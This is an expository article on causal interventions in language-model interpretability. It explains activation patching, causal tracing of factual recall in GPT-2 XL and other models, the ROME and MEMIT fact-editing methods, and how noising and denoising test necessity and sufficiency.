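# What causal interventions show about the function of language model components

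## Transformer components and interventions on them

Modern language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers and predict the next word or word fragment. Training sets the numbers inside the network, and engineers do not assign functions to its parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models compute their outputs, have to discover those functions afterwards. One of their main tools is the causal intervention, in which they run the model on a prompt, change the output of one internal part, and measure the effect on the prediction.

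Switching off a part of a model and seeing its answer change is often not enough to show what that part does. This matters when somebody wants to act on the result, say by correcting a false fact or removing dangerous knowledge. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a mechanism can pass causal tests and still give no reliable control over the behaviour.

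Interventions have an advantage over probes because they test whether a model uses the information in its internal state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as part of speech, from that state. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a probe may pick up information that is present by coincidence and that the model never uses.

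### The residual stream and what adds to it

A transformer first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, its embedding. From then on the model keeps one vector per token position, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention part and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. Each part takes the current stream as input, computes something, and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that the stream does no processing of its own. It is a running sum:

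stream after layer L = embedding + (attention 1 + MLP 1) + … + (attention L + MLP L)

The value of this sum at one layer and one token position is a hidden state.

The attention part has several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own vector to the residual stream. A head copies information from one token position to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all. An MLP layer works on each position separately, so it cannot move information between positions. It multiplies the residual stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The values between the two matrices are its neurons.

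Barez and colleagues give the usual account, in which attention heads route information, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts. The routing role follows more or less from the architecture, but the claim that MLPs retrieve facts is empirical and rests partly on intervention experiments, so using it as a premise to judge those experiments would be circular.

Here, a "component" is anything a researcher can intervene on: a head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed combination of many values. Directions are popular because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Weights are the matrices fixed by training, while activations are the values the model computes anew for each prompt.

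At the last position, the model multiplies the final stream by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, it exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results. Experimenters often report the logit difference between two candidate answers, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This measure is useful because the stream is a sum and unembedding is linear, so each component's contribution can be separated from the rest. However, the model rescales the final stream before unembedding it, so the contributions add up exactly only if one holds the scale factor fixed.

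### Two example tasks

In factual recall, a prompt gives a subject and a relation, and the model supplies the object. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which GPT models complete with "Seattle". The paper's method, causal tracing, suggested that MLP layers in the middle of the network contribute to this recall.

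*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), which involves completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". A model can solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Across 100,000 such sentences, the mean logit difference between the right name and the wrong one was 3.56. On a single prompt, that difference would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases but gave it a mean probability of only 49%, because other words also received some of the probability. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), with its own run and scoring, reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. How good a model is at a task, and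 hence how much an intervention damages it, depends on the measure used.

The model only has to select the answer "Mary" from the prompt, but the answer "Seattle" is not in its prompt and must somehow come from the model's weights.

### A causal graph that one can rerun

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, treat a network as a causal model in which "the compute graph is the causal graph". The prompt sets the external conditions, and known functions compute each activation from earlier ones and the logits from the activations. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a constant. In the notation of causal inference, do(A := a′) sets the output of component A to a′, whatever its inputs, and everything later is then recomputed.

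Vig and colleagues point out that causal effects are much easier to study in language models than in medicine. A doctor who gives a patient one drug never sees what another drug would have done to that same patient at that same moment, and has to compare averages over groups. A language model can process the same prompt any number of times, with a different intervention each time and everything else identical. McGrath and colleagues call the situation almost the opposite of ordinary causal research, because researchers know every parameter and can inspect every variable, but the variables come without meanings attached. It is therefore fairly easy to establish the size of an effect, but hard to explain what the component was doing in terms that a person would use.

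Most experiments compare two runs. The clean run is the model's computation on the original prompt. The corrupted run is its computation on a version that makes the behaviour fail or change. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which for the Space Needle might go like this:

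1. Run the clean prompt, "The Space Needle is in the city of", and save the activations.
2. Run a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of", but overwrite one MLP layer's output at the last token of the landmark's name with the saved value.
3. Compare the logits for "Seattle" and "Rome" with those of the unpatched runs. The result typically lies somewhere between them.
4. Repeat for every other component of interest.

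Denoising means patching a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. Noising means patching a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks.

Ablation aims to remove a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt. Wang and colleagues use averages rather than zero because zero is arbitrary and later components may rely on the average output as a constant offset. Averaging erases information that varies between prompts, such as which name a head outputs, but keeps what stays constant, such as the fact that it outputs a name at all. Replacing an output with its value on another prompt is the same operation as noising. Terms in this literature overlap, and Heimersheim and Nanda list "causal tracing", "resample ablation", "interchange intervention" and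 "causal mediation analysis" as other names for activation patching.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

When a researcher changes component A, later components receive a different input and change as well. McGrath and colleagues define three quantities that differ in how they count these later changes toward A's effect. Let Y be the output, M all the components between A and the output, a and m the normal values of A and M, and m′ the values of M when A is changed to a′.

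- Total effect: Y under do(A := a′), minus normal Y. Later components respond freely.
- Direct effect: Y under do(A := a′, M := m), minus normal Y. The experimenter freezes everything else at its normal value.
- Indirect effect: Y under do(A := a, M := m′), minus normal Y. A keeps its normal value while the others take the values that A's change would have caused.

In a hypothetical network with three nodes, component A adds 4 to the logit difference between "Seattle" and "Rome". Component B takes A's output as its input and adds half that amount, 2. The output node sums the two contributions, giving 6. Setting A to zero also removes B's contribution, so the logit difference falls by 6, although A contributes only 4 directly.

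| Run | A | B | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 2 | 6 | |
| Total effect: A removed, B responds | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Direct effect: A removed, B frozen | 0 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Indirect effect: A kept, B as if A were gone | 4 | 0 | 4 | −2 |

The question "How much does A matter?" therefore has three correct answers. The total effect can also be smaller in magnitude than the direct effect. If removing A had raised B's output from 2 to 3, the total effect would be −3, while the direct effect would still be −4. This kind of compensation happens in real models, and researchers call it self-repair.

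In the table, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because the output is a plain sum. They no longer add up when the same four runs are measured in probabilities. If "Seattle" and "Rome" were the only candidates, logit differences of 6, 4, 2 and 0 would give "Seattle" probabilities of 99.8%, 98.2%, 88.1% and 50%. The total effect would then be a loss of 49.8 percentage points, while the direct effect would be a loss of 11.7 and the indirect effect a loss of 1.6, together only about a quarter of the total. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) notes that, under the definitions Vig and colleagues use, the effects are guaranteed to add up only in a linear model. Vig and colleagues still found that they approximately add up for gender bias in GPT-2, which they call surprising.

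With the scale factor fixed, a component's direct effect on the logits is the change in its output multiplied by the unembedding matrix, so computing it does not require running the model again. But this measure omits effects that pass through later components, which can be large. A component at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the next word, since its contribution has to pass through an attention head to reach the last position. In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, ablating early layers had large total effects and almost no direct ones.

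The IOI task offers a concrete case. Wang and colleagues found three heads in the late layers that attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the output. They call them name mover heads, and these have a strong direct effect. Another group of heads steers the name movers' attention away from "John". Those heads do their work through the name movers, so anyone who looked only at direct effects would miss them. (Their test for directness, path patching, is slightly looser than the definition above: it blocks routes through other attention heads but lets MLPs respond.)

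Papers differ in what they mean by "total effect". McGrath and colleagues start from a change in a component, whereas Vig and colleagues start from a change in the prompt and measure how much of its effect passes through a component. In Vig and colleagues' example, GPT-2 continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6, and involves no intervention on a component. The indirect effect of a neuron is the change from keeping "nurse" in the prompt and giving that neuron alone the value it would have had with "man".

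Meng and colleagues follow this second usage. They define the indirect effect of a hidden state as the rise in the probability of the right answer when they restore that state in a corrupted run and recompute everything after it. Under the component-based definitions, this is a total effect.

### Four claims that one experiment may suggest

Suppose a researcher ablates a component, and "Seattle" drops from first place. Four conclusions suggest themselves, and they are different claims:

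1. The component affects the output.
2. The behaviour needs the component.
3. The component is enough for the behaviour.
4. The component stores the information.

Ablation can show that a component affects the output, for the prompts and replacement value the researcher used. But a component can affect the output without being needed for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues found two late heads in GPT-2 small that push against the correct name. Replacing what these heads send to the logits increased the logit difference, so the behaviour does not need that push.

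A task can also depend on a group of components without depending on any one of them. The same model still performed well on IOI when Wang and colleagues knocked out any single MLP layer after the first, but it could not do the task when they knocked out all of them together. Testing the layers only one at a time would have led to the wrong conclusion that IOI needs none of them.

Showing that a component is sufficient for a behaviour requires restoring the behaviour, for instance by denoising, and even then the component is sufficient only while the rest of the model keeps running. A clean activation from layer 20 also carries the results of the 19 layers before it, so if restoring it brings back "Seattle", the computation that produced that answer may have happened in any of those layers.

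The fourth claim is about weights, but ablation and patching change only activations, and only for one run. For example, a head might copy "Seattle" from the landmark's position to the end of the prompt. Ablating it would remove the answer, and patching its clean output into a corrupted run may well restore it. The head could therefore satisfy the first three claims without storing anything about Seattle. In a real case, the name mover heads have a strong direct effect on "Mary", but their weights cannot contain the answer, since it changes with every prompt. The mistake is easier to make with factual recall, because some weights do store the information, and a component with a large effect looks like the obvious place. Meng and colleagues tested storage separately. After tracing activations, they rewrote the weights of a middle MLP layer to see whether the model would then give a different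 answer.

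## How causal tracing placed factual recall in middle layers

Causal tracing is a denoising experiment. Meng and colleagues write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). They corrupt the subject in a factual prompt, restore internal states from the clean run one location at a time, and look for the locations where this recovers the right answer.

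### Clean, noised and restored runs

The procedure has four steps.

1. **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt. The experimenter saves the hidden state at every layer and token position, and notes the probability of "Seattle".
2. **Corrupted run.** As soon as the model has turned the tokens into embeddings, the experimenter adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and leaves the other words alone. The noise has three times the standard deviation of token embeddings in ordinary text. The model then runs as usual, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
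3. **Restored run.** The model starts from the same noisy embeddings, but at one token and one layer the experimenter overwrites the hidden state with its clean value. The model computes everything after that point from the resulting mixture.
4. **Averaging.** The experimenter repeats this for every token and layer, uses ten draws of noise per prompt, and averages over many prompts.

The outcome is a grid, tokens by layers, in which each cell holds the rise in the probability of the right answer when that one state is clean. A rise of ten percentage points means more if the noise cost the model fifteen points than if it cost ninety. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore divide the rise by the amount that the noise took away:

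fractional tracing effect = (restored − noised) / (clean − noised)

A fractional effect of 0 means restoring the state did nothing, and 1 means it undid all the damage. In the Space Needle example, the model splits the subject into the tokens "The", "Space", "Need" and "le", and adding noise to these four lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some state brought it back to 0.5 (a hypothetical value), the fractional effect would be (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.499 / 0.922, or about 0.54. The raw rise is close to the fractional effect here because the clean probability is near 1 and the noised one is near 0. For a fact with a clean probability of 0.27 and a noised one of 0.085, a fractional effect of 0.54 would be a raw rise of only 0.10.

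### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Those last two probabilities are close to the averages in the main experiment. Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They kept only facts the model knew, meaning that its continuation named the right object before any other capitalised word. This standard is fairly lenient, and the right token had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run. Noise cut that to 8.47%. They give the average loss as 18.6 percentage points, which is the most that any restoration could be expected to recover on average.

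Restoring a clean hidden state had large effects in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers. This was expected, because the model computes its prediction from the final state at that position, so restoring that state must restore the answer. The other was the last token of the subject, the "le" of "Needle", in the middle layers. Restoring a single state there recovered nearly half of the average loss, even though the model computes that state without using the later words "is in the city of".

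| Restored from the clean run | Token | Peak layer | Average rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last of subject | 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten consecutive MLP outputs | Last of subject | 17 (centre) | 6.6 |
| Ten consecutive attention outputs | Last of subject | not given | 1.6 |
| Ten consecutive attention outputs | Last of prompt | 32 (centre) | about 8.0 |

(The appendix gives 15.0% as the average restored probability for the hidden state at layer 15. That would be a rise of about 6.5 points, so it does not quite fit the 8.7 in the main text.)

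The hidden-state row is not directly comparable with the other two, because a hidden state is the running sum up to its layer, whereas an MLP or attention output is one addition to that sum. The experiment used windows of ten layers because restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect. Meng and colleagues took this weak effect to mean that the decisive information builds up over many layers. Because each window spans ten layers, the table cannot be used to identify one MLP layer as the place of recall. The second and third rows can be compared with each other, since their windows have equal length and sit at the same token, and they show that the MLPs recovered about four times as much as attention.

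Averages also hide differences between facts. When Meng and colleagues picked the best window of MLP outputs separately for each prompt, the probability of the right answer rose to 23.6% on average, close to its clean value, compared with 15.0% for the best fixed window. Some of that difference must come from picking the maximum of many noisy numbers. But the individual traces do vary, and the last subject token, which matters most on average, is not always the decisive one. For "Windows Media Player", the first word, "Windows", is decisive for naming the manufacturer. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the word "Electric" hardly matters, and for the place where Madame de Montesson died, the model seems to rely mainly on "Madame".

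The same two sites appeared in GPT-2 Medium and Large and in two bigger open models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), though at different layers. In the bigger models, attention had a more visible effect in the first layers at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues suggested that attention weights may store more of the associations in these models, or that the models may have to combine the words of a name within a layer or two because they have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL.

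### Cutting the MLPs out of the path

A clean state at layer 5 of the token "le" can help the prediction by two routes. It gives clean input to the MLPs in later layers at the same token, and attention heads can carry it to later tokens. To separate these routes, Meng and colleagues restored the state again while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run. The clean state could then affect the answer only by routes that avoid those MLPs.

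With the MLPs frozen, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such difference between layers. A natural explanation is that a clean state in a low layer contains the intact name, which helps only if the MLPs above can process it. A clean state in a higher layer already contains what those MLPs have added, which attention can then use.

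The severing experiment is better evidence for the MLPs' role than the grid of effects. A middle-layer state might show a large effect in the grid just because it lies on the path from the subject to the answer. The severing experiment shows that the answer depends on something the MLPs at this position do to the signal, and the layers where the effect of freezing them fades indicate roughly where they do it.

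### The key-value hypothesis

From these results Meng and colleagues proposed the "localized factual association hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, each middle-layer MLP receives an input at the subject's last token that identifies the subject, and outputs properties of that subject which the model memorised in training. The outputs add up over the middle layers, and attention in the high layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact equally well.

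The proposed storage mechanism is a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. The vector of neuron values inside an MLP is the key, k, and the MLP's output is the value, v. The MLP's second matrix, W, maps the key to the value, so Wk = v. If training has set W so that the key for "Space Needle" yields a vector that favours "Seattle", and the key for another landmark yields a vector for its own city, then W works as a lookup table. When there are more pairs than W can fit exactly, W minimises the squared error of WK ≈ V, where the columns of K are the keys and the columns of V are the corresponding values.

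### ROME: writing one new fact

Seen this way, changing a fact means making W return a new value v\* for one key k\* and disturbing the other pairs as little as possible. Meng and colleagues call their method Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Its update is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ and Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The original matrix W is a least-squares solution, so it satisfies WC = VKᵀ. Requiring that Ŵk\* = v\* introduces a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, and changes the condition to ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Subtracting the original condition from the new one and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update, which is called rank-one because the change is a column vector times a row vector.

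The formula also gives the edit's side effects on other keys. The output for any key k changes by the correction v\* − Wk\* multiplied by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*. This multiplier is 1 for the edited subject's key and 0 for keys that don't overlap with it after C adjusts for how common each pattern of neuron values is. Similar subjects have similar keys, so they get part of the change.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method needs three ingredients:

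- **The key.** The experimenter runs the model on the subject's name after various short random texts, reads the neuron values at the last subject token in the chosen layer, and averages them. For GPT-2 XL this is layer 18.
- **The value.** Gradient descent searches for an MLP output at that token which makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was, so that the landmark does not turn into something else.
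- **The statistics.** Nobody knows which keys the model saw in training, so the matrix C comes from 100,000 neuron vectors that the model produces on Wikipedia text.

Only then do the weights change, and an edit takes about two seconds on one graphics processor.

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and questions about similar subjects. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the new object was more probable than the old one in 100% of cases on the edited prompt and 96.4% on paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, whose facts should not have changed, the true object was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did as well on the edited prompt but reduced the neighbour figure to 40.4%. In free text, some edits had sensible consequences. After an edit that placed Liberty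 Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond. Other edits produced text that strayed from the subject. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

The edits also work in only one direction. An edit that places the Space Needle in Paris does not change the model's answer when the prompt gives the city and asks for the landmark.

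Meng and colleagues then repeated the edit at different layers and tokens. It generalised best at the last subject token and around layer 18, within the range they had identified by tracing, and they took this as confirmation of the hypothesis. Both results were averages over many facts. When Hase and colleagues compared tracing effects with edit success for individual facts, they found almost no relation.

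ROME's algebra also requires few assumptions. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* applied the method to three kinds of matrix in Mamba (2024), a language model that is not a transformer, because any linear map can be treated as an associative memory. The key-value interpretation can therefore apply to every matrix in a network, so singling out the MLPs requires separate evidence.

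### MEMIT: spreading many facts over several layers

ROME writes one fact into one layer. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended ROME to thousands of facts with MEMIT. They repeated the severing experiment on GPT-J and found that freezing the MLPs made a large difference up to about layer 8. They edited every layer from 3 to 8 rather than picking one layer in this range.

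For each fact, gradient descent first finds a target z for the hidden state at layer 8, at the last subject token, that would make the model give the new answer. The difference between z and the current state h is the change that the six MLPs have to produce together. MEMIT then works upwards from layer 3. At layer l it tries to add

(z − h) / (8 − l + 1)

to the MLP's output. So layer 3 takes on a sixth of the difference, layer 4 a fifth of what then remains, and so on until layer 8 takes on all that is left. If every layer delivered its part exactly, each would contribute one sixth. In practice each change also alters the inputs of the layers above, so MEMIT runs the model again after each step and measures h anew.

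Within a layer, MEMIT writes all the facts at once. If K₁ holds the new keys and R the additions wanted for each, the change in the weights is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ stands for the keys already in the memory, with an adjustable weight that decides how strongly to protect them. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT pursue the same objective, to preserve old pairs while memorising new ones. ROME demands that the new pair hold exactly, while MEMIT counts errors on new pairs alongside errors on old ones and minimises the total, which is what lets it process a batch in one formula.

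After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J on a question-answering benchmark, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of their paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before the edits. When ROME was applied 10,000 times in a row, the model gave the new answer to only 21.0% of the edited questions, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%. MEMIT's success fits the idea that recall builds up across a range of MLPs, but it would also be expected if many small changes do less damage than one large one, which is the reason Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues give for spreading the edit.

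### Enrichment and extraction

Causal tracing shows where restoring a clean state helps, but reveals little about what the state contains or how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the sentence. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied that route in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, mainly by blocking parts of the computation in otherwise clean runs. They used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each model.

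The first intervention, attention knockout, prevents the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions over a window of layers. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45%. The last position thus collects information about the relation ("is in the city of") first and about the subject afterwards.

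Geva and colleagues next examined what information the subject's last token holds by the time the model uses it. They passed its hidden state through the unembedding matrix, as if it were a final state, and listed the fifty highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", the list in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". They scored each list by the share of its tokens that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, whereas averaging the subject's raw embeddings gave about 4%. Zeroing ten consecutive MLP layers early in the network reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. They call this process subject enrichment, and their results support Meng and colleagues' finding that MLPs at the last subject token are important. But the results place much of this process in earlier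 layers, and the MLPs supply a broad collection of associations, of which the requested one is a small part.

The model still has to select "Seattle" from that collection. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the attention output at the last position in at least one layer, read through the unembedding matrix, had the model's eventual answer as its top token. For MLP outputs, the figure was 31.3%. In the attention cases, the answer's average rank in the subject's own state was about 1,000 and attention moved it to first place, so attention was apparently not just copying an answer that already ranked first.

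In about 30% of these extraction events in GPT-2 XL, and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues also found a head whose weights alone map a subject token to the answer. Some of the association between subject and object therefore seems to lie in attention weights, which goes against the view that MLPs hold the facts and attention only transports them. This evidence is weaker than the rest because, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge, reading weights and early hidden states through the vocabulary only approximates what they encode.

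### Recall in other model families

Both studies used GPT models from 2019 to 2022. Later tracing has mostly found the same two sites in other models. *Too Late to Recall* (2025), which used a gradient-based approximation of activation patching, found them in every language model it tested, with early attention as well as early MLPs active at the subject's tokens. The sites were the same in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B when a picture replaced the subject's name. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared models that write from left to right with diffusion models, which fill in masked words. Both kinds had an MLP-dominated site at the last subject token and a later, attention-dominated site at the answer, but the peaks were weaker in the diffusion models, so recall is probably more spread out in them.

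The details generalize less well. For facts about drugs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) found that early MLPs matter, as expected, but that tokens in the middle of a drug group's name had much larger effects than its last token. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) studied models that replace each MLP with many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, it identified layer 44, far above the peaks in GPT-2 XL or GPT-J, and one expert that contributed repeatedly.

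In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge to the MLP account. They compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that the models got right. When they restored clean outputs at the last subject token, early MLPs had the largest effects in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, early attention layers stood out instead.

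The severing test did not agree. Choe and colleagues took the layers with the most concentrated effects, held either their attention or their MLP outputs at corrupted values, and measured how much of the average restoration effect disappeared:

| Model | Attention severed | MLPs severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

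By this measure, MLPs matter more than attention in all four models, and the Qwen models depend on attention less than GPT-2 XL does. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates attention's role because information can flow around a blocked attention layer. So they ran a third test, in which they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top fifty predictions were still related to the subject. In this test, blocking early attention substantially reduced the number of related predictions in the Qwen-based models, and they concluded that these models store a large part of their facts in early attention.

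The results do not fully support that conclusion. The third test differs from the second in both its intervention and its measure, which counts any word related to the subject, not just the right answer. Blocking early attention could also impair recall even if attention stores nothing, because the model must combine "Space", "Need" and "le" into one name before it can look anything up. Choe and colleagues tested a version of this objection by rebuilding the prompts with single-token subjects, which need no combining. Early attention still had larger effects in the Qwen-based models than in the GPT ones. It therefore probably plays a larger part in Qwen, but what it contributes is still unknown.

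Architecture may not explain the difference either. LLaMA and Qwen use the same type of attention, and neither MLP width nor number of heads separates the two groups of models. Vocabulary size does separate them, with about 152,000 tokens in the Qwen-based models and at most about 128,000 in the others. But Choe and colleagues doubt that vocabulary size alone explains the difference, because LLaMA-3.2-1B has a vocabulary comparable in size to Qwen's and still shows a pattern closer to GPT's. Results also vary within families. Blocking early attention did the clearer damage in LLaMA-3.2-3B, and early attention also had a strong effect on restoration in GPT-2 Large. The DeepSeek models mostly resemble the LLaMA or Qwen models their developers started from, which suggests that the pattern is already in place before DeepSeek's further training.

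### What tracing measured and what its authors concluded

Meng and colleagues ask where a language model stores its facts and conclude that their results "confirm an important role for mid-layer feed-forward modules in storing factual associations". They also say they understand how the facts are stored.

Causal tracing measured how much restoring clean activations at a given layer and token raises the probability of the right answer when the subject is corrupted with noise. The severing experiment showed that much of this effect passes through the MLPs at the subject's last token. These findings are well supported for GPT-2 XL and related models, but they concern recall during a run. The claim that the MLPs store facts is about weights, which tracing doesn't change, so that claim depends on the evidence from ROME.

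ROME established that one middle MLP layer can hold a new association that survives rewording of the prompt. This doesn't show that the old association was in the same layer, because an edit could also work by overriding an answer that the model assembles from several places. The question is harder to settle if, as conjectured, any middle MLP could store any fact equally well, because an edit at layer 18 should then succeed no matter which middle layer stored "Seattle".

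## Necessity, sufficiency and the two directions of patching

Causal tracing shows that restoring the clean hidden state at the last token of "Space Needle" in a corrupted run recovers much of the lost probability of "Seattle". It does not show that corrupting only that state would stop the model from predicting "Seattle". A component may be sufficient to restore an answer without being necessary for it, or the reverse, so noising and denoising can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

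### Necessity and two kinds of sufficiency

Noising and ablation test whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour fails without it. "Sufficient" has two meanings, and authors do not always say which they mean. A component is sufficient to restore a behaviour if copying its clean activation into a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. It is sufficient in isolation if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated. Researchers often have this second meaning in mind when they call a group of connected components that performs a task a circuit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, defines a circuit as a part of the model's computation that can fully recreate the behaviour on its own.

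Barez and colleagues turn necessity and sufficiency into scores for a set of components S:

necessity = 1 − (performance with S ablated) / (normal performance)

sufficiency = (performance with everything except S ablated) / (normal performance)

The second score measures sufficiency in isolation. An appendix to the same survey also defines sufficiency as the case where only S is active, but it proposes testing this by patching S into a corrupted run, a test that a component can pass without meeting the definition.

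Suppose component A carries the identity of the landmark and component R carries the relation "is in the city of". The model outputs "Seattle" only if A carries the identity of a landmark in Seattle and R carries this relation. The corrupted prompt names another landmark but keeps the relation, so R carries the same information in the clean and corrupted runs.

| Run | A | R | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
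| Clean prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted prompt | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt, A denoised | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean prompt, everything but A ablated | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A is sufficient to restore the answer only when R has the right value. R already had that value in the denoising experiment, so the experiment could not show that the answer depends on R. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that distinguish the two politicians, but it will miss a component that represents only that the answer should be a country, because its activation is the same in both runs.

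The reverse inference fails too. Another component might block the answer and be active only on the corrupted prompt. If the experimenter sets every component except A to zero, the blocking component is off and A may produce the answer. If the experimenter instead denoises A in the corrupted run, the blocking component is still active and the answer does not return.

### AND gates, OR gates and sums

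Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the two directions of patching with a component C that depends on two others, A and B. A and B are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the behaviour occurs when C is 1.

| Run | A | B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noising A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

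With AND, noising A breaks the behaviour, while denoising A restores nothing because B is still corrupted. With OR, noising A does nothing because B is still clean, while denoising A restores everything. The same holds for B. A researcher who only denoised would therefore miss both inputs of the AND gate, and one who only noised would miss both inputs of the OR gate. (Heimersheim and Nanda's text on the OR case twice has "denoising" where the logic requires "noising".)

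In a transformer, an AND gate can arise when a late attention head needs both the output of an earlier head and some other input. Backup heads, which take over when a researcher ablates the head that normally performs the task, behave roughly like an OR gate.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third case, the ADDER gate, in which C is the sum of A and B. C is 2 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 1 after either operation on A, so each input has half the full effect in both directions. If C stays intact, each input of an AND gate has a necessity score of 1 and an isolation score of 0. For an OR gate the scores are 0 and 1, and for an ADDER gate both are ½.

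The way a researcher scores the output partly determines which of these structures they see. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy can make one contributor among many look decisive, or hide it. Suppose A and B each add 3 to the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, and the rest of the model contributes −4. The difference is 2 with both inputs, −1 with one and −4 with neither, so the model answers correctly only with both. Measured by accuracy, this sum looks like an AND gate. If the rest of the model contributes −2 instead, the values are 4, 1 and −2, so either input is enough for a correct answer and the sum looks like an OR gate.

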